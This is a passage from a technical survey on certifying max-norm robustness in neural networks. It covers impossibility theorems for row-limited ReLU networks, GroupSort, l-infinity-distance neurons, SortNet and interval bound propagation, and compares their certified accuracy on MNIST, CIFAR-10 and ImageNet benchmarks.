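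They also saw a milder version of this conflict in MNIST networks. ReLU networks with a Euclidean Lipschitz limit of 10 reached a constant of only about 8, and in the most tightly constrained networks about 10% of the units were always on. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to other norms, including the max norm, and showed that when layers meet the corresponding gain limit, a ReLU network can have the full slope of 1 on at most one of its linear pieces.

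A different activation can prevent weak gradients, but it does not solve the whole problem. The absolute value, for example, has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it never weakens a gradient. Neumayer and colleagues studied activations whose shape the network learns, and proved that those with three straight pieces are as expressive as any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each coordinate separately. With one input, such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, but Neumayer and colleagues left the case of several inputs open.

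Zhang and colleagues showed that the answer is no for the max norm. Their inequality holds for any activation that never moves two values further apart, including ReLU, the absolute value and learned activations, and even when each neuron has a different activation. Even with two inputs, these networks can't approximate the maximum function with an error below 1/4.

The two-input maximum also shows where the loss occurs. It can be written as

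$$\max(x,y) = \frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{|x-y|}{2} .$$

A first layer can compute (x + y)/2 and (x − y)/2, since the absolute weights in each row sum to 1. The activation leaves the first value unchanged and takes the absolute value of the second. Adding the results would give max(x, y), but this takes weights of 1 and 1, which exceed the row limit. Halving the weights gives max(x, y)/2 instead. When x is larger, the two values being added have gradients (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2), each with an ℓ1 norm of 1. With weights of 1/2, these combine to (1/2, 0), which has an ℓ1 norm of only 1/2. The row limit on the linear layer causes this loss, since the activation doesn't weaken either gradient.

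### Why the Euclidean norm is different

In the Euclidean norm, the same construction gives the maximum without loss. The first layer rotates (x, y) by 45 degrees to get (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, the activation takes the absolute value of the second coordinate, and another rotation produces the maximum and the minimum. Anil and colleagues use a version of this construction to show that, under Euclidean norm constraints, the absolute value is as expressive as sorting numbers in pairs. In the max norm, each rotation has a Lipschitz constant of √2, so scaling both to be 1-Lipschitz halves the output.

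The rotation also shows why the proof of Zhang and colleagues does not carry over to the Euclidean norm. Over the pairs (0, e₁) and (0, e₂), each coordinate moves by a total of 1. After the rotation, each moves by a total of √2, so the total can exceed its value at the input. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not apply to this norm.

Repeating the construction on pairs of values gives the maximum of any number of inputs. On the OR examples, a Euclidean network can therefore reach the best possible Euclidean radius of 1/2, which converts to a max-norm radius of 1/(2√d). This is √d times the upper bound for networks with row limits, even though row limits were designed for the max norm.

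| Inputs d | Best possible max-norm radius for OR | Euclidean network, after conversion | Limit for standard max-norm networks | Smallest possible error on the maximum, standard max-norm networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 784 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.00064 | 0.4994 |
| 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.0090 | 0.00016 | 0.4998 |

These figures are for OR alone. In the Euclidean norm, it is harder to prove that layers with limited gains can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, and Zhang and colleagues listed this as an open problem for networks that sort in pairs. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved such a result for ReLU networks with residual layers of the form

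$$x \mapsto x - \tau\, W^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad \|W\|_2 \le 1,\ \ 0 \le \tau \le 2 .$$

Each layer adds its input back but is still 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. With two inputs, W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer returns exactly the maximum and minimum of the inputs. ReLU is therefore not too weak when it is used in a layer of this form.

Murari and colleagues prove that these networks can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm on a bounded region. The first version of their theorem requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, with no separate limit on the first linear layer. The second version explicitly limits every layer and needs a width of only d + 3, but it adds linear layers between the residual ones. For networks with several class scores, Brau and colleagues say the general question is still open.

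The result does not extend to inputs measured in the max norm. For example, if W is a single row of 784 equal entries with Euclidean length 1, and τ = 2, the layer acts as a reflection when its ReLU unit is on. This reflection preserves Euclidean length, but the absolute values in each row of its matrix sum to 2.99, so it can almost triple the max norm of a change in the input.

### Bounds on the whole network

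The impossibility theorems apply only to networks in which every layer separately meets the row limit, so they do not rule out a robust classifier built from ordinary layers. Neumayer and colleagues note that if the only requirement is that the network's true Lipschitz constant be at most 1, ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, in the max norm or any other ℓp norm. The maximum is easy to build from ReLU units, but it is hard to prove that the resulting network is 1-Lipschitz.

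A network for OR with 1,024 inputs can find the largest input, M, in ten rounds of the two-input construction. The row limits halve the result in every round, so the output is M/1,024. With scores of M/1,024 and (1 − M)/1,024, the margin is 1/1,024 on every test case. If we know only that each layer is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is 1/2,048, exactly the theorem's limit. But the network answers "yes" whenever M is above 1/2, so its true radius is 1/2. The certificate gives a smaller radius only because it uses a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the network's true constant is 1/1,024. Using the true constant gives a certified radius of 1/2.

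Huster and colleagues tested a bound of this kind on networks with one hidden layer. It uses the formal Lipschitz constant, which treats both layers together instead of multiplying their gains, but lets any combination of ReLU units be on at once. For |x|, this gives the correct constant of 1. They trained MNIST networks with this bound, using the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, and got better certificates than by penalising the product of gains. Along one line through the input space, the trained network's slope varied more than is possible for any ReLU network with the same product bound, so the extra freedom was useful in practice.

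The formal constant can still be too large, and it becomes arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate many times. Bounding deeper networks this way also takes much more computation, and the results may be loose, as with the 18-layer network discussed earlier. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a carefully bounded ordinary network could give good max-norm certificates with a reasonable amount of computation. The alternative is to keep the layer-by-layer bound, which takes little computation, and add operations that compare coordinates with one another, such as sorting or measuring max-norm distances.

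## Networks built from sorting and from max-norm distances

Neither sorting a list of numbers nor measuring its max-norm distance from a fixed point can enlarge a change to the list in the max norm. GroupSort, ℓ∞-distance nets and SortNet use these operations to get past the limits on ordinary layers. A certifiable network needs a known Lipschitz constant, and all three designs have a max-norm constant of at most 1 by construction. Brau and colleagues stress that it also needs a way to make its certificates large enough to be useful. This has been harder to achieve, mainly because these networks are difficult to train.

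### Sorting within groups

Anil and colleagues kept the linear layers, in which the absolute values of each row's weights sum to at most 1, and replaced the activation with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups of equal size and sorts each group. They call the version with groups of two MaxMin, because it turns each pair into its maximum and minimum. FullSort treats the whole layer as one group.

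Sorting is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm. Suppose that no value in a group changes by more than ε. Before the change, at least k values were at least as large as the k-th largest. Afterwards, those values are no more than ε below the old k-th largest, so the k-th largest has fallen by at most ε. The same argument with the old and new values swapped shows that it has risen by at most ε. Every sorted value therefore moves by at most ε, even if the inputs have changed order.

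MaxMin handles the examples that standard Lipschitz networks fail on. To compute |x|, a linear layer outputs x and −x, and MaxMin picks the larger. The product of the gains is 1, whereas a ReLU network needs a product of at least 2. A single MaxMin step computes the maximum of two inputs. MaxMin can also do everything ReLU can, since applying it to x and 0 gives ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x).

If depth is unlimited, the group size does not affect what the networks can represent. FullSort can imitate MaxMin by adding a different large constant to each pair, so that the pairs cannot mix. For example, adding (10, 10, 0, 0) to (0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1), sorting from largest to smallest and subtracting the constants gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1). MaxMin layers can imitate FullSort by carrying out a bubble sort, with linear layers between them that only reorder the values.

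Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks with row limits can approximate every function h that is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm on a closed and bounded region. The proof needs two facts about these networks:

- For any two points x and y, some network agrees with h at both. A linear score is enough. It reads the coordinate in which x and y differ most, and since h is 1-Lipschitz, the weight never has to exceed 1.
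- The maximum and the minimum of two networks are also networks of this kind. One runs the two side by side and applies MaxMin to their outputs. Stacking their weight matrices adds rows but does not increase any row's sum. If one network is shallower, extra layers can copy its values forward.

For a fixed point x and allowed error ε, each point y has a network that agrees with h at x and y. By continuity, this network stays below h + ε in some neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region. The minimum of their networks is below h + ε everywhere and equals h at x, so by continuity it is above h − ε in some neighbourhood of x. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods of different points x also cover the region, and the maximum of the corresponding minima is a network within ε of h everywhere.

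The stacking step fails if every layer has a Euclidean limit, because stacking two matrices can raise the largest singular value. Two stacked identity matrices, for example, have a largest singular value of √2. The theorem still covers inputs measured in the Euclidean norm, or any other ℓp norm, if the first layer's gain from that norm to the max norm is at most 1 and all later layers have row limits.

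### How deep a MaxMin network must be

The theorem allows any depth, and MaxMin networks need a lot of it. In a standard Lipschitz network, a neuron's total movement over a list of input pairs cannot exceed that of the input coordinate that moves most. A MaxMin step can double this total, because the maximum of two values can follow one of them on some pairs and the other on the rest. A network with M linear layers has M − 1 MaxMin steps, so its output's average movement over the pairs from the earlier proof is at most 2^(M−1)/d instead of 1/d. For any order statistic, some point x in the unit cube therefore satisfies

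$$|f(x) - x_{(k)}| \ge \frac12 - \frac{2^{M-2}}{d}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove this bound for networks of any width. Setting M = 1 gives the limit for standard networks. The table lists the bound's values for CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072.

| Linear layers | Smallest possible error on any order statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4998 |
| 4 | 0.499 |
| 8 | 0.479 |
| 11 | 0.333 |
| 12 | 0.167 |
| 13 | 0 for the maximum |

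The error is always at least 1/4 for depths up to log₂ d rounded down, which is 11 for d = 3,072. Thirteen layers are enough to compute the maximum, since 12 rounds of pairwise comparisons reduce 3,072 values to one. For the other order statistics, a depth proportional to log d is enough.

Some functions need far more layers. Zhang and colleagues show that for inputs made of zeros and ones, each row of weights in a MaxMin network can be assumed to have a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The network is then a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, but Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that most yes-or-no functions of d bits need on the order of 2^d/d gates. The depth must therefore grow in proportion to d. No fixed depth works for every d, which is consistent with the approximation theorem.

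The MaxMin networks in earlier work had at most four layers, because deeper ones are hard to train. Anil and colleagues train theirs with a hinge loss,

$$\sum_{i\neq y} \max\big(0,\ \kappa - (f_y - f_i)\big),$$

which penalises every wrong class i whose score comes within κ of the correct class y. After each training step, they project every row back to its limit. Their MNIST networks multiply the output so that the Lipschitz constant is K = 1,000, and κ is 0.1K or 0.3K. A margin of that size certifies a max-norm radius of 0.05 or 0.15, because both scores can move. (The paper gives the condition for a radius of ε as a margin above Kε/2, which is too weak by a factor of four. It should be 2Kε.)

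These networks certified almost no MNIST images at a budget of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of depth, but the bound concerns order statistics, and nobody has shown that recognising digits requires them. Training difficulty probably matters too. One FullSort layer computes every order statistic directly, yet in Anil and colleagues' tests with row limits, FullSort misclassified about twice as many unaltered digits as MaxMin. It also did much worse than MaxMin without limits, so sorting a whole layer seems hard to train in itself.

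### Neurons that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, gave up weighted sums altogether. Each neuron in their network compares its input with a learned vector w and outputs the largest difference, plus a bias:

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b .$$

With x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), w = (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) and b = 0, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is the largest, 0.6. This function is nonlinear, so the network needs no separate activation. A small output means the input is close to w, so the network negates the last layer's outputs to get class scores.

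As in the nearest-neighbour classifier, moving x by δ changes its distance to w by at most ‖δ‖∞. Each neuron's output therefore changes by at most this much, and the max norm of the layer's change is the largest of these changes. So each layer is 1-Lipschitz, and so is the whole network. This holds for every choice of w and b, so training doesn't need to limit the weights or use projection.

The same design fails with any finite p. A single ℓp-distance neuron is still 1-Lipschitz in the ℓp norm, but a layer has many neurons, and if n of them all change by 1, the layer's output changes by n^(1/p) in that norm. For 5,120 Euclidean-distance neurons, this is a factor of 72 per layer. Other researchers had built networks from ℓ1 distances to save computation, but those networks have no comparable guarantee.

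### What distance neurons can compute

A neuron outputs the largest of its inputs if every entry of w and the bias equal −c, for a large constant c. With inputs 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and c = 10, the distances are 10.2, 10.9 and 10.5, and subtracting 10 from the largest gives 0.9. If only one entry of w is −c and the others are zero, that coordinate always has the largest distance, and the neuron outputs its value. If that entry is +c instead, the neuron outputs the value with its sign reversed.

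Zhang and colleagues show that two layers are enough for any order statistic on a bounded region, and for any yes-or-no function of zeros and ones. The median of three numbers, for instance, is

$$\max\{\min(x_1,x_2),\ \min(x_1,x_3),\ \min(x_2,x_3)\}.$$

Three neurons in the first layer compute the minima with their signs reversed, and one neuron in the second layer reverses the signs again and takes the maximum. The network stays shallow but can become extremely wide. Computing the median of 784 inputs this way would take more than 10²³⁴ neurons in the first layer.

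The 2021 paper also proves that ℓ∞-distance nets can approximate any function g that is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm on a bounded region. The usual proof for ReLU networks adds up many small bumps, but a sum of 1-Lipschitz functions need not be 1-Lipschitz. Zhang and colleagues take a maximum instead. They place a grid over the region so that every point is within ε/2 of a grid point. Over each grid point z they put a pyramid whose peak has height g(z) and whose sides have slope 1 in the max norm:

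$$f_z(x) = g(z) - \|x - z\|_\infty .$$

Since g cannot fall faster than the pyramid's sides, every pyramid lies on or below g, and so does their maximum. At any x, the pyramid over a nearby grid point z comes close to g:

$$g(x) \le g(z) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = f_z(x) + \|x-z\|_\infty + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \le f_z(x) + \varepsilon .$$

The maximum of the pyramids is therefore within ε of g everywhere. A network of width d + 2 can compute this maximum. In each layer, d neurons copy the input forward, one computes the current pyramid, and one stores the highest value so far. But the number of pyramids is about (1/ε)^d, or 10³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 0.1. The theorem rules out a gap like the one in standard networks but does not show that a network of practical size is enough.

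A much smaller network is enough to classify a given set of images. In a follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues build the nearest-neighbour classifier from two layers of distance neurons. The first layer has one neuron for each training image, with w equal to that image, so the layer outputs the input's distance to every training image. The second layer has one neuron for each class. Its weights are a large constant C for the images of that class and 0 for the others, and its bias is −C. The largest difference is then C minus the distance to the nearest image of the class, and adding the bias leaves the negative of that distance, which is the class's score in the nearest-neighbour classifier.

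This network certifies every training image within a radius of half the class separation. For CIFAR-10 it needs 50,000 hidden neurons, only about twice the 25,600 in the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. They contrast this with a 2021 result by Mirman and colleagues, who showed that there is a dataset of just three points on which interval bound propagation cannot prove the same for any conventional network.

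This guarantee covers only the training images. For new images, a theorem in the 2021 paper bounds the error under attack when there are two classes. The bound is the share of training examples with small margins plus a term proportional to LW²/(δ√n), where L is the depth, W the width, n the number of training examples and δ an extra margin of at most 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that d does not appear in this bound, but the theorem requires W to be at least d. For six layers of 5,120 neurons and 50,000 images, LW²/√n is about 700,000, so the bound is not useful for an error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

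### Training with sparse gradients

A good ℓ∞-distance net exists for any well-separated training set, but it is hard to find with gradient descent. A neuron's output depends only on the input that differs most from its weight. If the differences are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the gradient is (1, 0, 0), and this example doesn't update the other two weights. The same happens in each earlier layer, so the gradient of a class score reaches only one weight per layer.

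The CIFAR-10 network has six layers and about 121 million weights. The margin involves two scores, so training on one image can change at most 12 weights if normalization is left out. Training on all 50,000 images can then change at most 600,000 weights, or 0.5% of the total. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' observation that fewer than 1% of the weights changed in an epoch (one pass through the training data) when they trained directly with the max norm.

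Their main remedy is to start with ℓp distances and raise p gradually. For the same three differences, the gradient of the ℓ8 distance is about (0.992, 0.016, 0.00003), so every weight receives some gradient. On CIFAR-10, they keep p at 8 for the first 100 epochs, raise it exponentially to 1,000 over the next 650 and use the exact max norm for the last 50. The guarantee applies only to the final network, in which p is infinite. Without any of their remedies, the network certified 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Raising p gradually was enough alone to increase this to nearly 33%.

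Three smaller changes deal with other side effects of using distances:

- **Mean shift.** Distances are never negative, so values build up from layer to layer. With random Gaussian weights and an input of zeros, the first layer already outputs about √(2 ln d), or 4 for CIFAR-10. Batch normalization, the standard cure, subtracts each neuron's average and divides by its standard deviation. The division would change the Lipschitz constant, so Zhang and colleagues only subtract the average. After training, the average is a fixed number and acts as the neuron's bias.
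- **Identity initialization.** In every layer with as many outputs as inputs, they set the j-th weight of neuron j to −10 before training starts. Input j then has the largest difference, and once the mean shift has removed the extra 10, the layer simply copies its input. With purely random weights, ten-layer networks fitted the training images worse than six-layer ones. With identity initialization they fitted them better, although accuracy on test images barely changed.
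- **Weight decay.** Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. That suits weighted sums, but the scale of a distance depends mostly on the largest weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the ℓp norm of the weights, with the same p as the neurons. As p grows, the penalty acts almost entirely on the largest weight. The benefit was small, and they left this step out of their follow-up paper.

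### A loss function for a changing Lipschitz constant

Zhang and colleagues found in the follow-up that raising p gradually caused another problem. The original training used a hinge loss, max(θ − m, 0), where m is the margin of the correct class. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 16/255 is enough to certify an image at radius 8/255. But the best results had come from θ = 80/255, five times as large, and smaller thresholds gave worse results even on the training images.

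In the trained network, only 1.62% of the training images had margins above θ. Training for 4,000 epochs did not raise the share above 2.5%. For nearly every image, then, the loss was just θ minus the margin, and the threshold had no effect. The network was learning to increase its average margin, regardless of whether any particular image reached the required 16/255.

The problem starts in the early epochs. With the bound of 568 calculated earlier for p = 8, a margin of 16/255 guarantees a radius of only 0.014/255. If the threshold is low, many images satisfy the loss while they are still very close to a class boundary, and training stops trying to move them further away. As p rises, the constant falls and the margins shrink with it, but by then the gradients are too sparse for training to restore the margins. A high threshold delays the problem but leaves the network maximising its average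 margin.

The new loss combines two terms, whose balance changes during training:

$$\lambda\cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(s\,f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \min\Big\{\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{m}{\theta}\Big),\ 1\Big\}.$$

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. It has no threshold and keeps decreasing as margins grow, whatever the Lipschitz constant, so it is suitable while p is small. But it is sensitive to the scale of the scores, and a 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its own output. The learned factor s scales the scores during training. It multiplies them all equally, so removing it afterwards does not change any prediction.

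The second term is a hinge loss capped at a maximum value. It is constant for misclassified images, which are unlikely to be certified late in training, and concentrates on images that are classified correctly but not yet robustly. The coefficient λ shrinks almost to zero as p rises, so the second term dominates when the network is nearly 1-Lipschitz and the margin measures robustness.

With this loss, the best threshold for the training images fell to about 2ε, as the theory of 1-Lipschitz networks suggests. The loss raised the same architecture's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to the 40.06% cited earlier, which means that much of the original weakness came from the training, not the distance neurons. The loss is less suitable for datasets with many classes, as Zhang and colleagues later found on TinyImageNet, which has 200.

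### Weighted sums of sorted inputs

SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, contains both earlier designs. Each neuron adds its own list of biases to the inputs, applies a 1-Lipschitz activation σ to each one, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum:

$$u(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[\sigma(x+b)\big]_{(i)}, \qquad \sum_i |w_i| \le 1 .$$

If each input changes by at most ε, so does each value after the activation and after sorting. The absolute weights sum to at most 1, so the weighted sum also changes by at most ε.

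A SortNet neuron becomes an ℓ∞-distance neuron when its activation is the absolute value, all its weight is on the largest entry and its biases are the negatives of the stored vector. SortNet reproduces GroupSort when it has no activation and uses large biases to keep the groups apart. It is more flexible than GroupSort because each neuron does its own sorting. In GroupSort, all the neurons that read from a group share its sorted values, so a bias that isolates one input for one neuron affects the others as well.

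But sorting thousands of inputs separately for every neuron takes too much computation. Zhang and colleagues avoid the sorting by fixing the weights as a geometric sequence, wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1) with ρ between 0 and 1, and learning only the biases. For nonnegative values, the weighted sum then equals the average maximum when each value is independently dropped with probability ρ, counting the maximum as 0 if every value is dropped.

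To see why, consider the i-th largest value. It is the largest one left exactly when the procedure keeps it, with probability 1 − ρ, and drops all i − 1 larger values, with probability ρ^(i−1). Multiplying these gives (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), which is its weight in the sum. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{largest value left}\big] = \sum_i (1-\rho)\rho^{\,i-1}\, x_{(i)} .$$

For the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 with ρ = 0.3, the possible outcomes are:

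| Largest value left | Values dropped | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Any of the others, or neither | 0.7 | 0.6300 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, and possibly 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.1050 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.063 | 0.0126 |
| None | All three | 0.3³ = 0.027 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.7476, the same as the weighted sum 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.063 × 0.2. The values must be nonnegative because an empty selection counts as 0, and the absolute-value activation ensures that they are.

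During training, the network uses a single random draw in place of the average, so each neuron only needs to find a maximum. Dropping inputs also reduces computation and may reduce overfitting, since it resembles dropout. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 14 seconds, compared with 19 for an ℓ∞-distance net. The estimate is correct on average for each neuron with given inputs, but not for the whole network, because taking a maximum is not linear and random errors in one layer do not average out in the next. The certificate applies to the network with exact weighted sums, and checking the CIFAR-10 test set took 8 seconds instead of under 2.

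With ρ = 0, the practical version is an ℓ∞-distance net. Raising ρ brings in the other order statistics but reduces how much a neuron can respond to any single input. If one input changes by 1, the sorted values change by at most 1 in total, so a first-layer neuron's output changes by at most the largest weight, 1 − ρ. In the logical OR example, with ρ = 0.3, the certified radius can therefore be at most 0.35, compared with 0.5 for an ℓ∞-distance net. This limit does not depend on d, unlike the 1/(2d) limit for standard networks.

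On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues certified clearly more images with values of ρ above zero than with ρ = 0 under the same training, so the benefit of the extra order statistics seems to outweigh the weaker response. They choose ρ by cross-validation. It is still an open question how to train SortNet efficiently with learned weights, or with a learned ρ for each neuron.

### Convolutions and later uses

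The main versions of all three designs are fully connected, so their structure doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours. Distance neurons can also form a convolution, in which each neuron measures the distance between a small patch of the image and a filter shared across positions. The layer is still 1-Lipschitz because no patch can change by more than the whole image does.

Zhang and colleagues tried a convolutional version in 2021, using an eight-layer network followed by a small conventional one. It needed over four times as much computation as the fully connected version and certified slightly fewer CIFAR-10 images. The test was not thorough, because they reused the fully connected network's training settings. The SortNet paper still lists convolutional designs as future work.

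Later researchers have used the designs outside image classification. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses SortNet as the policy network of a reinforcement-learning agent, which chooses actions based on observations. The Lipschitz bound limits how far a small error in an observation can shift the network's output. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) stacks ℓ∞-distance neurons on top of features that describe the shape of the data. The neurons' guarantee covers only the computation after those features, so a certificate for the original data also needs a bound on how much the features can change.

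## Certified accuracy of max-norm networks against other methods

The main alternative to a max-norm network is an ordinary network whose robustness is bounded separately for each image. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such a bound by tracking how far every neuron's value could move. Two groups, led by Mirman and by Gowal, introduced IBP as a training method in 2018, and most later work on max-norm certificates builds on it. Interval-trained networks now have clearly higher certified accuracy at small perturbation budgets, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the max-norm networks from 2022 are still about five points ahead.

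### How interval bounds work

A max-norm budget already defines an interval for each input, since a colour value x can end up anywhere between x − ε and x + ε. IBP carries these intervals through the network. If the inputs to a linear layer have interval centres c and half-widths r, the outputs have

$$\text{centres } Wc + b, \qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The last step bounds the gap between the correct class's score and each rival's. If every gap has a positive lower bound, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

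The bounds are valid but often loose. Suppose a network has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a score gap of h₁ + h₂ − 0.7. The input is (0.5, 0.2) and the budget is 0.1.

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Score gap | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The prediction is safe, but IBP can't prove it. Both units stay on, so x₂ cancels and their sum is 2x₁. IBP doesn't account for the x₂ they share, so its lower bound adds the smallest value of h₁, which requires x₂ = 0.1, to the smallest value of h₂, which requires x₂ = 0.3.

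Interval bound propagation (IBP) is at least as tight as the product of the layers' max-norm gains, because a layer can multiply the largest interval half-width by at most its gain, and ReLU never widens an interval. IBP can be much tighter, because a ReLU unit whose input stays below zero has an output interval of zero width. But if two layers undo each other without any units switching off, as in the Hadamard example, IBP still multiplies their gains, so it is loose for the same reason as the product.

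IBP training minimises the loss for the worst scores that the intervals allow, usually starting with a perturbation budget of zero and raising it gradually. The network learns weights that keep the bounds reasonably tight, partly by switching units off. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) note in *CTBENCH* that training methods with tighter linear bounds often produce worse networks, apparently because the loss becomes less smooth and harder to minimise.

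The main successors to IBP keep the intervals but use them more selectively:

- **CROWN-IBP** uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the final scores.
- **SABR** attacks the image to find a damaging change, then applies IBP to a small box around the changed image.
- **TAPS** uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss.

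The training losses of SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are not guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss. After training, a verifier tries to certify each prediction by splitting the problem into cases until it proves the prediction safe, finds a counterexample or reaches a time limit, typically 1,000 seconds per image. A Lipschitz certificate takes only one run of the network.

### A conventional network on top of a max-norm one

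In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They argued that making a network 1-Lipschitz everywhere is stricter than necessary, since only its behaviour near real images matters. They therefore replaced the last layer of an ℓ∞-distance net with a small conventional network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

To certify an image, they use the Lipschitz bound for the lower part and IBP for the upper part. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, neither does any of the lower part's 5,120 outputs. IBP then propagates intervals of that size through only two linear layers, which limits how loose its bounds become.

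On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the conventional head raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 35.42% but lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged images) from 56.80% to 50.80%. The head also compensated for a badly trained lower part. Without any of the special training steps for distance neurons, the hybrid certified 27.76% of the images and the plain network certified 7.02%.

On CIFAR-10, the improved loss function from the follow-up paper raised the plain ℓ∞-distance net's certified accuracy to 40.06%, well above the earlier hybrid's, and removed most of the need for a head. Adding a head to SortNet made little difference on CIFAR-10, but the head remained useful on datasets with many classes.

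### Results from 2021 and 2022

The table compares the max-norm networks with competing methods of the time. Most of the figures come from the SortNet paper by Zhang and colleagues, who timed most of the methods on the same type of graphics card. "IBP" is an improved version that Shi and colleagues published in 2021, and "head" means a conventional network on top. COLT, a 2020 method by Balunović and Vechev, certifies images with a mixed-integer solver.

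| Benchmark and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | GroupSort (MaxMin) | 97.0% | 2.0% | not reported |
| | COLT | 97.3% | 85.7% | not reported |
| | IBP | 97.67% | 93.10% | 35 s |
| | SortNet | 98.46% | 93.40% | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 70 s |
| | ℓ∞-distance net, 2022 | 60.61% | 54.12% | 19 s |
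| | SortNet with head | 67.72% | 56.94% | 13 s |
| | COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 252 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | COLT | 51.7% | 27.5% | 252 s |
| | ℓ∞-distance net, 2021 | 56.80% | 33.30% | 20 s |
| | IBP | 48.94% | 34.97% | 70 s |
| | ℓ∞-distance net, 2022 | 54.30% | 40.06% | 19 s |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | 14 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ℓ∞-distance net with head | 21.82% | 16.31% | 55 s |
| | IBP | 25.71% | 17.64% | 284 s |
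| | SortNet with head, larger | 25.69% | 18.18% | 156 s |
| ImageNet at 64 pixels, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 16.23% | 8.73% | 16,269 s |
| | SortNet with head, larger | 14.79% | 9.54% | 2,192 s |

The largest improvement is on MNIST, where SortNet certified 93.40% of the images and GroupSort only 2%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet was more than five percentage points ahead of IBP. Its lead over the 2022 ℓ∞-distance net was 33 of the 10,000 test images, which is too small to mean much. The ℓ∞-distance net's 40.06% is the median of eight training runs, whereas SortNet's median is reported separately from its headline figure.

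COLT had higher clean and certified accuracy than SortNet at 2/255, but it took about 19 times as long per epoch to train as SortNet with a head. Certifying the test set took about 100,000 seconds (more than a day) for COLT, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet.

The short training time mattered most on ImageNet. Even the smaller SortNet hybrid certified more of the images (9.02%) than CROWN-IBP, and each training epoch took 1/22 as long. The larger hybrid took four days to train on two graphics cards.

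### Interval training since 2022

In 2025, Mao and colleagues retested six interval-based methods with the same convolutional architecture (CNN7) and verifier. They tuned each method systematically and fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization. The next table compares their best result for each budget with the best max-norm network from 2022.

| Benchmark and budget | Max-norm network | Clean | Certified | Interval-trained network | Clean | Certified |
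|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | SortNet | 99.01% | 98.14% | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SortNet | 98.46% | 93.40% | TAPS | 98.56% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet with head | 67.72% | 56.94% | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet with head | 25.69% | 18.18% | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% |

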